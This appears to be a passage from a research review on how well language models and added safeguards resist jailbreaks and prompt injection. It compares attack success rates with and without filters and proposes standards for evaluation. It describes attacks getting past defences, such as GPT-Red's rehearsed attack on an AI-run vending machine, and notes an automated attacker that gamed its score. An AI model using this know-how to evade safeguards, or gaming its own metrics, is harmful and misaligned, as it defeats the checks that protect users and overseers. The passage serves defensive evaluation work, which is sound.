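Some of the improvement in recent products comes from safeguards outside the trained model. OpenAI attributes much of GPT-5.6's better resistance to cyber misuse to such safeguards, including classifiers that run on the model's internal activations. The jailbreak results above are consistent with this. With the product safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol refused an average of 29% of the prompts across the five categories, close to GPT-5.5 Thinking's 28%. Astra's much higher scores in the same test must come from the model itself.

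On Gray Swan's stored prompt injections, the attack success rate over 15 attempts was 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% for Astra. But Astra had its safeguards on, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from training.

The effect of an added defense is clearest when developers test the same model with and without it. Safeguards reduced the attack success rate at 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 from 78.6% to 57.1%. For the adversarially trained Gemini model, a warning in the prompt lowered the attack success rate in one test to 6.2%. Anthropic also found that safety instructions in its app's prompt improved how Claude Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests.

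In the AgentDojo results, PIGuard lowered the adaptive search's success rate far more than Meta SecAlign's training did, but it also nearly halved the number of ordinary tasks completed. Using both together gave about the same success rate as PIGuard alone but doubled the number of queries the attacker needed.

### What defenders can say in reply

Making attacks take more time and money has some value even if a determined attacker still gets through. Google argues that layers of defence force attackers to spend more or to use methods that are easier to spot. Banks and email providers work on the same principle. Gavish (2026) writes in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that indirect prompt injection is not a problem that one solves and moves on from. On that view, a defence should be measured by how much time and money an attack takes.

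Nasr and colleagues deliberately asked whether an attacker can break a defence at all. They accept that a defence can be secure if breaking it takes more computation than an attacker could feasibly use, but a day on a cluster of GPUs is feasible. That standard is reasonable for judging a claim that a model is secure, but too strict for deciding whether a defence is worth deploying, because many attackers are opportunists who will not run 800 queries.

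Defenders can also object that some tests give the attacker unrealistic access. The search against the filters had access to their confidence scores, and OpenAI's own testers could read Astra's private reasoning and its safeguard policies. A real attacker who sends hundreds of suspicious requests may also lose their account.

This objection has limits. The people in the contest won every challenge without knowing which defence they faced, or whether there was one. Attackers can also practise unobserved. GPT-Red, for example, developed its attack on a simulated copy of an AI-run vending machine and then achieved all three of its goals on the real one.

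Fixed tests are still useful too. They take few resources to run, and they use exactly the same attacks on every model, which an adaptive search cannot do. They also show whether a new version has lost protection that an older one had. A high success rate on a fixed test proves a weakness, but a low one is weak evidence that the model will resist the next attack. Fixed tests rank models fairly only if nobody chose the attacks because they worked against one of those models.

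### What a claim about unseen attacks needs

An evaluation can support a claim that robustness carries over to unseen attacks if it includes the following:

- A description of the training attacks and of how each test attack differs from them, with separate results for familiar and new ones.
- The same model without the adversarial training and, where affordable, one trained directly on the new attack, to give a transfer share.
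- Attacks tuned to the finished defence by someone who knows how it works, and continued until more searching stops helping. Both people and automated attackers should try.
- Success rates by number of attempts and by request, as well as the average.
- Results for the model alone and with its filters.
- Scores on ordinary tasks and harmless requests.
- A human check of the apparent successes. In the tests of StruQ, the automated attacker at one point learned to raise its score without achieving anything meaningful.

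Supporting a claim about model size also requires testing several sizes of one model family with the same adversarial training. The Gemini tests nearly meet the first requirement, because they separate replayed attacks from fresh ones and a familiar scenario from a new one. They would be more informative about unseen attacks if the search algorithms had also been new.
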